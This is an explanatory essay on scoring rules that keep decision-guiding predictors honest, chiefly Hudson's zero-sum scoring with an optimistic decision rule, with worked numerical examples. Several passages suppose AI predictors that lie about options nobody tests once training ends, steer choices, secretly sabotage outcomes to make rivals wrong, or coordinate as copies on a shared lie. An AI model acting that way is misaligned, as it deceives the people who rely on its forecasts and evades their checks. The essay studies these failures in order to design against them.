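They propose another score that needs no choice probabilities. Recall that the expected Brier penalty has one part for the forecaster's error and another for the unpredictability of the outcome. The predictor steers towards B because of the second part, so Boeken and colleagues estimate the first part alone and use that as the penalty. If the decision maker takes an option *n* times under the same forecast *f*, and a share *s* of the attempts succeed, the estimate is

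(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

The second term corrects for luck in the sample. Suppose the forecast for B is 25% and 6 of 20 attempts succeed. The squared difference is 0.0025, the correction is about 0.0111, and the penalty is −0.0086. Over many samples, an honest predictor's penalty averages zero for every option, however unpredictable the outcome is.

The predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision, and any exploration gives lying an expected penalty. At a 1% exploration rate, reporting A at 20% instead of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.0009, compared with zero for honesty. However, the decision maker needs at least two results for each option it scores, all under the same forecast. The method might suit a hospital with many similar patients, but it is useless for a decision that comes up only once.

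### Learning from rare draws

The theory so far assumes that the predictor can calculate its expected score. A system that learns by trial and error has to find out from its actual scores that honest predictions score higher on average, and weighting makes those scores noisy. In the running example with 1% exploration, honesty scores 0.223 higher than the lie on average, but the standard deviation of an honest predictor's score is about 7.3. It takes more than 1,000 rounds for the random error in the average score to shrink to the size of that difference.

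During those rounds, the decision maker takes B only about ten times. A lower exploration rate requires more rounds, because the predictor still needs roughly that many draws of B. At a rate of one in a million, it would need about 11 million rounds.

Agents can learn from such scores in simple settings. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. The agents faced a contextual bandit problem, which is a repeated choice in which the learner gets some information before each round and afterwards sees only the result of the option taken. They reported probabilities to a decision market and learned to solve the problem from their scores under a strictly proper decision scoring rule.

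Training may also avoid the commitment problem, because if the options and their results are simulated, the trainer can take bad options as often as it likes without harming anyone. In a 2023 online discussion of zero-sum scoring, one commenter argued that people who worry about commitment implausibly assume that an AI system perfectly optimizes its training objective. On this view, exploration works because the trainer often takes the unattractive options and so selects systems that forecast them well. A nominal probability such as 10⁻⁴⁰ would achieve nothing, because the trainer would almost never take those options during training.

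One of the people developing zero-sum scoring largely agreed, but thought it somewhat more plausible that training would produce a system that pursues the training objective itself, or something close to it. The disagreement matters once training is over and nobody takes bad options any more. A system that has acquired the habit of forecasting accurately may continue to do so, but one that works out which report will earn the highest score could notice that the draws have stopped and start lying about the options that nobody will test.

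## Scoring predictors against each other

Under weighted exploration, a single predictor stays honest only because the decision maker sometimes takes an option it believes to be worse. Hudson instead proposes asking two predictors the same questions and rewarding each for being more accurate than the other. The decision maker can then always take the option that looks best.

Hudson and a co-author first described this scheme in a 2023 forum post. In the full paper, from December 2024, Hudson calls the scoring rule "zero-sum" and the decision rule "optimistic". In the 2025 AAAI conference version, Hudson calls them "LSS" and "ISA" and numbers some theorems differently.

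### The zero-sum score

Each predictor gives a forecast for every option. The decision maker takes one option, sees the outcome, and works out each predictor's ordinary score for that option, using the logarithmic rule or any other symmetric, strictly proper rule. Call these ordinary scores *s₁* and *s₂*. With two predictors, the zero-sum scores are

- Predictor 1: *s₁* − *s₂*
- Predictor 2: *s₂* − *s₁*

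Suppose the decision maker takes option A, which predictor 1 put at 50% and predictor 2 at 20%. If A succeeds, the ordinary scores are −0.693 and −1.609, so predictor 1 gets 0.916 and predictor 2 gets −0.916. If A fails, predictor 2 had the better forecast, and predictor 1 gets −0.470. Since A's true probability of success is 50%, predictor 1's expected score is 0.223.

With *n* predictors, each one's score is its own ordinary score minus the average of its rivals' ordinary scores:

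*Sₖ* = *sₖ* − (sum of the other predictors' ordinary scores) / (*n* − 1)

These scores always add up to zero. If a third predictor joins the first two and also puts A at 50%, the two accurate predictors each have an expected score of 0.112, and the inaccurate one's expected score is still −0.223.

Under the logarithmic rule, if two predictors both give zero probability to what then happens, both ordinary scores are minus infinity and the difference between them is undefined. To avoid this, the designer can forbid forecasts of exactly 0% or use the quadratic rule, which has a lowest score. The designer can also pay each predictor a fixed fee for taking part, since honest predictors otherwise expect to earn nothing. The fee doesn't depend on what a predictor reports, so it doesn't change the incentives.

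Zero-sum scores predate their use in decisions. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, designed one for several people forecasting the same event, in which each person receives their own score minus the average score of the others. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended the idea to forecasters who stake different amounts of money, with all payouts coming from the stakes. For example, if two people stake $10 each on whether it will rain, one says 80%, the other says 40%, and it rains, a quadratic score gives the first person back $11.60 and the second $8.40.

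Lambert and colleagues proved that each forecaster does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and that an honest forecaster never expects to lose money. Both results hold even if the forecasters disagree about, for example, the chance of rain. But rain forecasts don't affect the weather, whereas forecasts that guide a decision also affect which forecasts will be scored.

### The optimistic rule

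When predictors disagree, the decision maker needs a rule for choosing among the options. Under the optimistic rule, it judges each option by the most favourable forecast any predictor gave it. Suppose one predictor puts A at 50% and B at 25%, and another puts A at 20% and B at 30%. The decision maker judges A at 50% and B at 30%, so it chooses A. In the hospital example, the most favourable forecast is the one with the lowest risk of death.

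When the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast for each option, a single honest forecast is enough to keep a good option under consideration. If the decision maker used the least favourable forecast instead, one predictor could rule out A by putting it at 20%, even if the rival truthfully put it at 50%. The decision maker would then take B and never test the lie. Other ways of combining forecasts can also work, under conditions described in the next section.

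### Why steering the choice gains nothing

Suppose the decision maker will take A whatever predictor 1 reports. Predictor 1 can't change its rival's score, so subtracting that score doesn't affect which report scores best. Predictor 1 therefore still faces a strictly proper scoring rule, and it does best by reporting what it believes about A.

That ensures honesty about the option taken, but a lone predictor's main incentive is to change which option is taken. When two predictors both know the true probabilities, switching from A to B in the running example makes the outcome easier for both to predict. Both honest scores rise by 0.131 and the difference between them stays the same, so neither gains from the switch. A predictor would also gain nothing by making the outcome harder to predict, since its rival's score would fall by just as much.

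Both points show up in a simple formula. Call the error of a forecast the amount by which its expected ordinary score falls short of an honest forecast's. The error is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecast is true. For a forecast of 20% when the truth is 50%, it is −0.693 − (−0.916) = 0.223. Each predictor's expected ordinary score equals the honest expected score for the option taken, minus its own error. The honest expected score is the same for both predictors, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

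expected score of predictor 1 = error of predictor 2 − error of predictor 1

How predictable the option is no longer matters. Only the errors remain.

Zero-sum scoring gets around Othman and Sandholm's limit, which is that a symmetric rule that gives a lone predictor no reason to steer the choice is in effect a flat fee. Against an honest rival, a predictor that reports honestly has an expected score of zero for every option, so it has no reason to steer. Its expected score falls below zero if it misreports the option taken, so the rule isn't a flat fee.

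### The running example with two predictors

The table shows what two predictors can expect when the decision maker follows the optimistic rule. Each pair of numbers gives the forecast for A, followed by the forecast for B.

| Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 | Option taken | Score of 1 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% (true) | 50%, 25% (true) | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% (true) | A | −0.223 | +0.223 |
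| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% (true) | B | −0.253 | +0.253 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | B | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the lie that worked for the lone predictor. It now fails because the rival still forecasts 50% for A, so the decision maker takes A and scores the false forecast.

In the third row, both predictors tell this lie and the decision maker chooses B. Neither does worse than if both had been honest, but this is not an equilibrium, because either could do better by switching to the truth about A. The decision maker would then choose A, and the predictor that switched would expect to gain 0.223 while the other would expect to lose the same amount.

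The last row isn't one either, although the correction works differently. Both predictors put B at 60%, so the decision maker chooses it. If one predictor corrects its forecast for B to 25%, the decision maker still chooses B because of the other's 60% forecast, and the honest predictor's expected score is 0.253.

When predictors are scored against each other, the hospital no longer has to withhold care from any patient to get honest predictions. If one predictor puts the risk of death with extra care at 91% and the other puts it at the true 20%, the hospital uses the 20% estimate and gives the care. The first predictor's expected score is then −1.445.

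### The proof

Hudson's main theorem covers two or more predictors and any number of options and outcomes. It assumes that the predictors all know the true probabilities and that the decision maker follows the optimistic rule. Under these conditions, it is an equilibrium for every predictor to be honest. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the option it would choose if it knew the true probabilities, and every predictor forecasts that option honestly. Below, A is the option that is truly best.

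Honesty is an equilibrium. Suppose everyone is honest and then one predictor changes its report. Whichever option the decision maker then takes, the rivals have no error on it and the predictor's own error is zero or more, so its score can't rise above the zero it already had.

The rest of the proof rules out equilibria in which the decision maker takes a worse option or gets a false forecast for the best one. It starts from the fact that every predictor's expected score is zero in any equilibrium. A predictor can guarantee an expected score of at least zero by forecasting every option truthfully, because it then has no error on whichever option the decision maker takes, and its rivals' errors can't be negative. So no predictor has a negative expected score in equilibrium, and because the scores add up to zero, none can have a positive one either.

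Next, no forecast in an equilibrium can make an option look better than A truly is. Suppose one did. The decision maker takes the option with the best-looking forecast, which must also look better than A truly is. No option is that good, so this forecast is false. Any other predictor could report the truth about the option taken. The false forecast would still look best, so the decision maker would still take the same option. The truthful predictor would have no error and at least one of its rivals would, so it would expect a score above zero. No predictor can expect more than zero in an equilibrium, so these reports were not an equilibrium.

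No predictor can make A look worse than it is, either. If one does and another tells the truth about A, the decision maker takes A, because no other forecast looks better than the truth about A. The truthful predictor has no error on A and the one that understated it does, so the truthful predictor could expect a score above zero, which is again impossible in an equilibrium.

Every predictor must therefore report the truth about A, and no forecast for any other option can look better than A's. The decision maker chooses A, and would make the same choice from any one predictor's forecasts alone.

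The proof relies on the optimistic rule in two places. First, an inflated forecast keeps its option in the lead while a rival corrects the error. Second, one true forecast is enough to bring an option that others have understated back into contention. The theorem doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for the options not taken, although a predictor never gains by lying about them when its rivals are honest.

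#### What the tie-breaking assumption does

The proof assumes that every false forecast for A is either better or worse than the truth, and that one option always ranks above the others. Hudson ensures both by giving the decision maker a tie-breaking procedure that ranks even options with identical forecasts.

Suppose a predictor inflates its forecast for B to exactly 50%, the true figure for A. If the procedure breaks the tie in favour of B, the inflated forecast counts as better than the truth about A, so the argument against overstatement rules it out. If the procedure breaks the tie in favour of A, the decision maker takes A and the inflated forecast does no harm.

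Ties can also arise between two forecasts for the same option. An investor who cares only about the chance of a profit doesn't care how the remaining probability is divided between breaking even and a loss. If a forecast gave the right chance of a profit but the wrong chance of a loss, it would be false, but the option would look just as good to the investor as it would under the true forecast. The tie-breaking procedure ranks such forecasts too, so one of the two arguments always applies.

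Hudson notes that the assumption simplifies the proofs but is not crucial. The 2023 post proved a version without it, in which several options may be equally good and the decision maker always takes one of them.

### When one predictor knows more than the other

The cancellation depends on both predictors having the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, an honest predictor expects its score to equal the rival's error on the option taken, judged by its own beliefs. This gives it a reason to steer the decision maker towards the option it thinks the rival is most wrong about.

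Suppose A really succeeds with probability 60% and B with probability 20%. An informed predictor knows this, but its rival believes that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 52% of the time, and reports those numbers. The informed predictor can be honest or understate A:

| Informed predictor's report for A | Its report for B | Option taken | Its expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (true) | 20% (true) | A | 0.020 |
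| 40% (false) | 20% (true) | B | 0.218 |

The informed predictor gains very little by reporting honestly, because the rival is only slightly wrong about A. If the informed predictor instead reports 40% for A, the highest forecast for A is the rival's 50%. This is lower than the rival's 52% for B, so the decision maker chooses B. The informed predictor then gains about ten times as much, because the rival's error on B is large, but the decision maker's chance of success falls from 60% to 20%.

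The rival has no incentive to object. It assigns B a 52% chance of success while its opponent reports 20%, so it expects to gain 0.252. Both predictors can expect to gain because each calculates its expected score from its own probabilities. Neither can raise that expected score by changing its report.

A smaller mistake by the rival would have protected the decision maker. If the rival had put A at 55% and B at 52%, A would have stayed in the lead even if the informed predictor understated it. To get B chosen, the informed predictor would have had to put B above 55%, even further from the truth than the rival's forecast. It would have done best to be honest, even though the rival would still have been badly wrong about B.

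Even when the rival ranks the options correctly, the informed predictor can sometimes expect a higher score from misreporting. Suppose A succeeds with probability 60% and B with probability 50%, and the rival puts A at 52% and B at 1%. If the informed predictor is honest, the decision maker takes A and the predictor's expected score is only 0.013. If it instead puts A at 50% and B at 53%, the decision maker takes B and its expected score is about 1.61. The predictor gains because its error on B is small, while the logarithmic rule penalizes the rival's 1% forecast very heavily.

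In an example from the 2023 post, two predictors forecast how a user will rate films. They are equally good, except that one always predicts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The other therefore has a reason to get the user to watch *Pulp Fiction*, however good or bad the alternatives are.

At the extreme, a rival that knows nothing and gives every outcome the same probability for every option gets the same ordinary score whatever happens. The other predictor then gets the score it would get alone, plus a constant, so it again prefers the most predictable option. The optimistic rule still limits its influence over the choice. With two outcomes, the ignorant rival puts every option at 50%, so the other predictor can't make any option look worse than that. It can bring a good option down to a tie, but whether its preferred option is then chosen depends on how the decision maker breaks ties.

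#### Attempts to relax the assumption

Hudson spent a large part of the project looking for a scoring rule and a decision rule that would keep predictors honest when each has private information, and came to doubt that such a pair exists. One difficulty is that a predictor's forecast for option B counts only if the decision maker chooses B, and that choice depends on what the other predictors report. The choice of B is therefore evidence about what the others know. A careful predictor should forecast what will happen with B given that the decision maker chooses it, which may differ from what the predictor currently believes about B.

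Predictors might be able to pool their information before the decision. Hudson conjectured that if they start from the same prior beliefs, receive different evidence and make repeated public forecasts, some scheme would lead them all to the beliefs they would hold if they had shared all their evidence. This is hard to prove because a predictor may gain by giving a misleading forecast early on, which causes its rivals to make larger errors later.

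Another approach is to make the predictors as alike as possible. Hudson considers the assumption of shared beliefs less worrying when both predictors are part of the same AI model. Predictors of similar ability may also find it hard to guess which options the other is wrong about. Steering would then offer little gain and could easily backfire. This protection could fail with very capable predictors, which may be good at finding each other's mistakes.

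### Interests outside the score

The theorem also assumes that each predictor cares only about its expected score. A predictor that prefers one option for some other reason may accept a lower score to get that option chosen.

Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, shows how serious this is for a single expert. A manufacturer is deciding whether to expand a factory and asks a division manager how likely demand is to be high. The firm will learn what demand is whether or not it expands, so it can always check the forecast. But the manager also wants the expansion, which would bring a larger budget and more staff, and the firm doesn't know how much the manager wants it. Suppose that, whatever the manager believes about demand, the manager's interest in expanding could have either of two strengths. Cowgill proved that no contract that asks only for the forecast can then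 both keep the manager honest and let the forecast affect the decision, however close the two strengths are.

The contract pays both types of manager the same amounts for the same report. If honesty is optimal for both, the gap between their expected payoffs must stay the same as their belief about demand changes. This gap equals the difference in how much they want the expansion, multiplied by the chance that the firm expands, so that chance can't depend on the forecast.

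Cowgill's theorem doesn't apply directly to two predictors, because a firm with only one expert has nobody to compare the expert with. An honest rival increases the score a predictor must give up to pursue an outside interest. Suppose one predictor in the running example would also benefit if the decision maker took B. Its rival is honest and keeps A at 50%, so understating A doesn't work. The predictor would have to put B just above 50%, which lowers its score by 0.131. It will do so only if it gains more than that from B being chosen.

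This protection is weaker when the options are closer together. If B's true chance of success were 43%, reporting it as just above 50% would lower the predictor's expected score by only about 0.01. Even a tiny interest in which option is chosen can therefore change some decisions, but only those in which the decision maker has little to lose.

Competition between the predictors is less effective at keeping them honest if both want B to be chosen. Suppose each reports just below 25% for A and the true 25% for B. Either could raise its score by about 0.144 by telling the truth about A, but then B would no longer be chosen. If getting B is worth more than 0.144 to each predictor, neither will tell the truth, and the joint lie is an equilibrium.

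Larger rewards for accuracy help when predictors are scored against each other, but not when there is only one predictor. If the decision maker multiplies every score by ten, the two thresholds rise to 1.31 and 1.44.

#### Wanting to win

A zero-sum score rewards a predictor's expected margin over its rival, not finishing first. According to *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, a forecaster who instead wants to finish ahead of a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

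Suppose an event has a 25% chance of happening and a rival honestly forecasts 25%. A predictor that also forecasts 25% ties. If it forecasts 24% instead, it scores better than the rival whenever the event doesn't happen, so it wins three times out of four. Its expected zero-sum score falls by only about 0.0003, because it loses more when the event happens than it gains when the event doesn't. A predictor that maximizes its expected score will therefore forecast 25%, while one that maximizes how often it wins will forecast a lower number.

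This gets worse in large competitions. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) models many forecasters competing to predict a small number of yes-or-no events whose probabilities they all know. Each forecaster picks one possible set of results and reports it as certain, instead of reporting the probabilities. The winner is whoever happened to pick the right set, so winning is no sign of a well-calibrated forecast. A developer who kept only the top scorer from a large group of AI predictors could create the same incentive, even if the scores were zero-sum.

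#### Influence by other means

The theorem assumes that predictors can affect the outcome only through the decision maker's choice. A predictor that can also act on the world could make its rivals wrong. Suppose it secretly ensures that A will fail, then gives A a 1% chance of success while an honest rival says 50%. The decision maker takes A, and the saboteur scores 0.683 when it fails. Zero-sum scoring gives the predictor a reason to do this, because the sabotage makes the outcome more predictable only for the saboteur.

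### Predictors that act together

In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing its report alone, but several might still gain by coordinating. Hudson therefore also defines a strong equilibrium, in which no group of predictors can change their reports together so that at least one member does better and none does worse.

Honest reporting also meets this stricter condition, as long as the predictors have the same beliefs and care only about their scores. If all of them conspire, their scores add up to zero, so they have no joint gain to share. If only some of them conspire, the honest predictors outside the group have no error and each expect at least zero. The group can then expect at most zero in total, so it can't divide that total in a way that gives one member more than zero and none less. Lambert and colleagues likewise found that, when forecasts can't affect the events, a group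 maximizes its total payout only if all its members are honest.

However, the predictors also lose nothing if they all conspire. The two liars in the third row of the earlier table score zero, just as honest predictors do. The agreement is unstable because either can score 0.223 by breaking it. Neither has reason to fear retaliation, which keeps people to such agreements in many kinds of repeated dealings. A predictor that breaks the agreement can be honest from then on, and its expected score will never fall below zero, whatever the other one does. To keep the agreement, the conspirators would need a motive outside the score, such as a shared interest in B.

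Two copies of the same AI system might coordinate without any agreement. Copies satisfy the assumption of shared beliefs, but each may also realize that the other reasons exactly as it does. If a predictor expects its copy to submit the same report it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports, so the score gives it no reason to be honest, even about the option taken. The theorem assumes that each predictor treats its rival's report as fixed. Decision theorists associate this way of reasoning with causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its own choice would cause. Ensuring that an AI system reasons this way, and continues to do so, is an open problem.

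## Turning several forecasts into one choice

When two predictors disagree about an option, the decision maker has to settle on one forecast for it before comparing it with the others. Under the optimistic rule, the decision maker uses the more favourable forecast. This is because a forecast that makes an option look too good tends to get the option taken, which tests the forecast, while one that makes it look too bad tends to keep the option from being tried.

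### Why the decision maker believes the better forecast

In the running example, suppose the decision maker believes the worse forecast for each option. If one predictor puts A at 20%, the decision maker takes B, even if the rival predictor is honest. The rival can get A chosen only by lying too. If it lowers its forecast for B to 10%, the decision maker takes A, which now looks better at 20%, and the rival earns 0.223.

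Even this remedy fails if the first predictor gives A a 0% chance of success, which it can do under the quadratic score without risking an infinite loss. The rival can't forecast less than 0% for B, so it can at most force a tie. Unless ties go to A, the decision maker chooses B and both predictors score zero. The first predictor then neither gains nor risks anything by lying about A, because A won't be tried and the forecast won't be tested. Any outside interest in B, however small, is therefore enough reason to lie. Under the optimistic rule and the logarithmic score, that interest would have to be worth more than 0.131.

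In 2017, Scott Garrabrant described a similar obstacle for agents that make decisions with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. The algorithm works like a market in which programs bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and uses the market to estimate what each choice would pay. A trader with most of the market's money can bet that taking the $10 would pay nothing. The agent then takes the $5, and the market cancels all bets about the $10. The trader gets its money back and can do the same in the next round. Other traders may have more accurate estimates, but they have too little money to move the price.

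In an online discussion of Hudson's work, one commenter suggested giving each trader a twin with the same knowledge and making their joint earnings zero-sum. A trader could then no longer profit by steering the agent towards predictable outcomes. But the prices for choices the agent never makes would still come from earlier betting, and nothing would correct them.

Exploring at random is one way around the obstacle, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't think a theory of rational choice should require it. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and consults many hypotheses, each recommending one option and promising a reward for it. The hypotheses bid against each other in an auction. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays the amount it promised and receives the reward the agent gets. A hypothesis that keeps promising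 too much runs out of money, and the agent doesn't need to test one that promises less than it already expects. Because each promise covers only the recommended option, no hypothesis can stop the agent from trying an option that another one recommends.

#### Optimism in bandit algorithms

Bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options whose average rewards they don't know, use optimism for much the same reason. If an option does badly in its first few trials, an algorithm that trusts the average may never try it again and so never discover that it was unlucky. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard remedy, which Lai and Robbins introduced in 1985. The algorithm picks the option with the highest value of

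average reward so far + √(2 ln(*T*²/*δ*) / *N*),

where *N* is the number of times it has tried the option, *T* is the total number of rounds, and *δ* is a small number that sets how generous the estimate is. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the algorithm gathers experience.

Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and *δ* is 0.1. The algorithm has tried one option 400 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and a second option 100 times, with an average of 0.3. Their optimistic values are 0.78 and 0.87, so it chooses the second option. If that option's average stays at 0.3, its optimistic value falls below the first's after 38 more trials, and the algorithm goes back to the first.

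*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains why this kind of optimism corrects itself. An algorithm that acts on an optimistic estimate either earns a large reward or soon gets results that show the estimate was wrong, and then drops it.

A bandit algorithm has to go through some bad rounds to discover false optimism. When predictors compete, the prospect of a bad score is supposed to remove that optimism before the decision maker acts. The optimistic rule can therefore work for a one-time decision if the predictors foresee how they will be scored.

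### What the optimistic rule ignores

If one adviser gives an operation a 90% chance of success and another gives it 10%, few patients would ignore the second. Hudson acknowledges that a decision maker may be unwilling to throw away half of the information when forecasts conflict.

The discarded half can be valuable. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters. Both are calibrated, which means that when either gives a 1/3 chance of rain, it rains on a third of those days.

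| Period | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Neither forecaster alone can tell the dry middle period from one of the wet ones. Anyone who reads both forecasts and knows that both are calibrated can work out the last column exactly. But someone who hopes for dry weather and believes the more favourable forecast gets 1/3 every day, and so learns nothing about which days are wet. Averaging the forecasts gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which distinguishes the dry period from the wet ones but gets the probabilities wrong.

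Hudson's theorem does not cover these forecasters, because it assumes that they don't hold different information. If forecasters have the same beliefs and their reports are in equilibrium, they agree about the option taken, and the optimistic rule leaves out nothing that matters for the choice.

Honest mistakes cause a further problem. Suppose A succeeds with probability 50%, and each predictor's forecast for it is independently equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A third option, C, is well understood, and both predictors correctly put it at 53%. The optimistic rule takes A whenever at least one predictor overestimates it, which happens three times out of four. Averaging takes A only when both overestimate it, which happens one time in four. With ten predictors, the optimistic rule would take A about 99.9% of the time. Like the bandit algorithm, the optimistic rule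 favours options that are hard to forecast, but in a one-off decision the decision maker has no later round in which to use what it learns.

The loss is small here because A is only 3 points worse than C. Hudson points out that, for reasonable preferences, slightly noisy forecasts still lead to a nearly optimal choice under either rule.

Weighted exploration requires the decision maker to sometimes take an option it believes to be worse. The optimistic rule also requires a commitment, because the decision maker must be prepared to act on a forecast that another predictor contradicts. It never has to do this in equilibrium, but the predictors must believe that it would. If they expect it to believe the worse forecast instead, a predictor can again safely forecast that A will be a disaster.

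### Averaging two forecasts

A decision maker who wants to use both forecasts can average them for each option and choose the option with the best average. Hudson proved that this also works with two predictors and a zero-sum score, as long as the decision maker's preferences satisfy the Independence axiom.

The axiom is about mixing distributions. Take two distributions over outcomes, *a* and *b*, and mix each with the same third distribution *c* in the same proportion. The axiom requires the decision maker to rank the two mixtures in the same order as the originals:

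*a* ≻ *b* if and only if *wa* + (1 − *w*)*c* ≻ *wb* + (1 − *w*)*c*,

where ≻ means "is better than" and *w* is any weight above 0 and up to 1. Anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies it. So does someone who ranks options by one goal and uses a second goal only to break ties.

An investor who rejects anything with more than a 5% risk of ruin may reverse a preference between two investments when each is mixed equally with the same third one. This investor prefers a safe investment with a low return to one with a high return and a 6% risk of ruin. But if the third investment can't lead to ruin, mixing it in lowers the 6% risk to 3%, and the investor may then prefer the mixture with the higher return.

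The average of two forecasts is an equal mixture of them, so the axiom guarantees that if one predictor's forecast stays fixed, the other can always improve the average by giving a more favourable forecast.

Suppose A succeeds with probability 50% and B with probability 45%. One predictor falsely puts A at 20% and truthfully puts B at 45%. Its rival has several possible replies:

| Rival's report for A | Rival's report for B | Average for A | Average for B | Option taken | Rival's expected score |
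|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 45% (true) | 35% | 45% | B | 0 |
| 50% (true) | 20% (false) | 35% | 32.5% | A | 0.223 |
| 50% (true) | 10% (false) | 35% | 27.5% | A | 0.223 |

If the rival reports honestly, A is still not chosen. The rival has to misreport B to get A chosen and profit from the other predictor's lie. Under the optimistic rule, an honest report would have been enough to do both.

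The second reply in the table works in general. The rival tells the truth about A and copies the first predictor's false forecast for A onto every other option. Each average then contains that false forecast once, so by the Independence axiom, the choice between A and another option depends only on how the truth about A compares with the first predictor's forecast for that option. A is chosen as long as the first predictor has not made any other option look better than A really is. If it has, the rival can profit by getting the most exaggerated option chosen and forecasting that option truthfully.

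These false replies are not stable either. If the rival reports B at 10%, the first predictor can lower its forecast for A to 4%, which brings A's average down to 27%, just below B's 27.5%. The decision maker then takes B, and the first predictor gains 0.406 from the rival's false forecast. The rival can reduce this possible loss to about 0.094 by reporting B at just under 25%, the smallest false report that gets A chosen. Hudson's theorem guarantees that the decision maker takes A in every equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that predictors who keep adjusting their reports will reach one.

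### Averaging three or more

With three predictors, averaging their forecasts can lead to the worse option even in equilibrium. Suppose A would succeed with probability 60% and B with probability 55%, but all three predictors report 1% for A and 55% for B. The decision maker chooses B, all three forecasts for B are correct, and each predictor scores zero.

One predictor acting alone can't change the choice. Even if it reports 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages are 34% for A and about 37% for B, so the decision maker still takes B. Each predictor therefore does best by forecasting B truthfully. The reports are an equilibrium in which the decision maker takes the worse option.

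Adding predictors usually makes an average more accurate, but here it also makes a shared lie harder for any one of them to correct. If all *n* predictors submit the same two forecasts, no single predictor can reverse the choice when the two forecasts differ by more than 1/(*n* − 1). That threshold is 50 percentage points for three predictors and 10 for eleven.

Two predictors acting together can correct it. If both report A at 60% and B at 30%, the averages are about 40% and 38%, and the decision maker takes A. Each of the two expects to earn 1.047, and the third expects to lose 2.094. Hudson proved that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups can coordinate like this. But a designer may not want to rely on coordination, because predictors that share an outside interest could also coordinate to lie.

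Another solution, from Hudson's 2024 preprint, is to sometimes leave one predictor out of the average at random. The decision maker averages everyone's forecasts with probability 1 − *ε* and excludes each of the *n* predictors with probability *ε*/*n*. Hudson states that this works for any number of predictors, though the conference version does not include it.

In the three-predictor example, whether the joint lie is an equilibrium depends on how the decision maker excludes predictors. Suppose it excludes each one independently with probability 1/300. It then excludes exactly two about once in 30,000 decisions, so any given predictor is the only one left about once in 90,000. A predictor that tells the truth about both options loses nothing when the decision maker takes B, and gains 2.094 when it is the only one left and the decision maker takes A. The joint lie is therefore no longer an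 equilibrium, although the expected gain from breaking it is only about 0.00002. If the decision maker instead excludes at most one predictor at a time, with a total probability of 1%, the joint lie remains an equilibrium. To get A chosen even when one of the others is excluded, a predictor would have to put B at 46% or lower, and what it usually loses by that false forecast outweighs the rare gain.

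A simpler solution is to use only two predictors, which is enough for every version of the scheme.

### Believing one predictor at random

The decision maker can also pick one predictor at random and take the option that predictor rates highest. Hudson proved that this works with two or more predictors. It does not require the Independence axiom.

Suppose a predictor reports honestly. If the draw selects it, the decision maker takes A, and the predictor gains from any error its rivals made about A. If the draw selects another predictor, the honest one can't lose, because it has no error on any option. No predictor can expect more than zero in an equilibrium, so every predictor must be right about A. Each must also be right about the option it rates highest, because the decision maker takes that option when the draw selects that predictor. A predictor that is right about both must rate A highest.

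The draw therefore makes no difference to the choice in equilibrium. In the three-predictor example, any one of the predictors can break the joint lie by being honest. It has a one in three chance of being drawn and gains 2.094 if it is, so its expected gain is 0.698.

The three rules differ in how well they handle a dishonest predictor. Suppose again that A succeeds with probability 50% and B with probability 45%, and that one predictor tells a single lie while its rival is honest. Each cell gives the decision maker's chance of success, followed by the liar's expected score.

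| Lie | Optimistic rule | Averaging | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 20% | 50%, −0.223 | 45%, 0 | 47.5%, −0.112 |
| B at 52% | 45%, −0.010 | 50%, 0 | 47.5%, −0.005 |

Averaging handles the exaggeration better than the optimistic rule does, but it handles the understatement worse. Under averaging, the understatement changes the decision without penalizing the liar. Under the optimistic rule, a predictor facing an honest rival can change the decision only by making a worse option look better than A really is. The decision maker then takes that option, which tests the false forecast. This is a good reason to prefer the optimistic rule when the predictors might have interests of their own.

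Under the random draw, as under the optimistic rule, every lie that changes the decision lowers the predictor's expected score, but the loss is smaller. In the running example, a predictor that prefers B can report about 37.5% for both options, with B very slightly higher. The decision maker then chooses B half the time, and the predictor gains from the lie if having B chosen is worth more than about 0.068 to it. Under the optimistic rule, the threshold is 0.131.

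The decision maker must also commit to following the draw. If it selects a predictor that recommends an operation, the decision maker has to go ahead even if the other predictor gives that operation a 5% chance of success. Unlike weighted exploration, the scheme doesn't divide by the probability of the draw, so the decision maker doesn't need to know the exact probability of believing each predictor, as long as each had some chance.

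### Options described too loosely

All of these rules start from a list of options, and the forecast for a vaguely described option can influence how that option turns out. Suppose someone choosing between pizza and a burger for lunch asks how likely they are to enjoy each, without specifying a restaurant. A lone predictor that prefers predictable outcomes could use its forecast to steer them towards a chain where every burger is the same.

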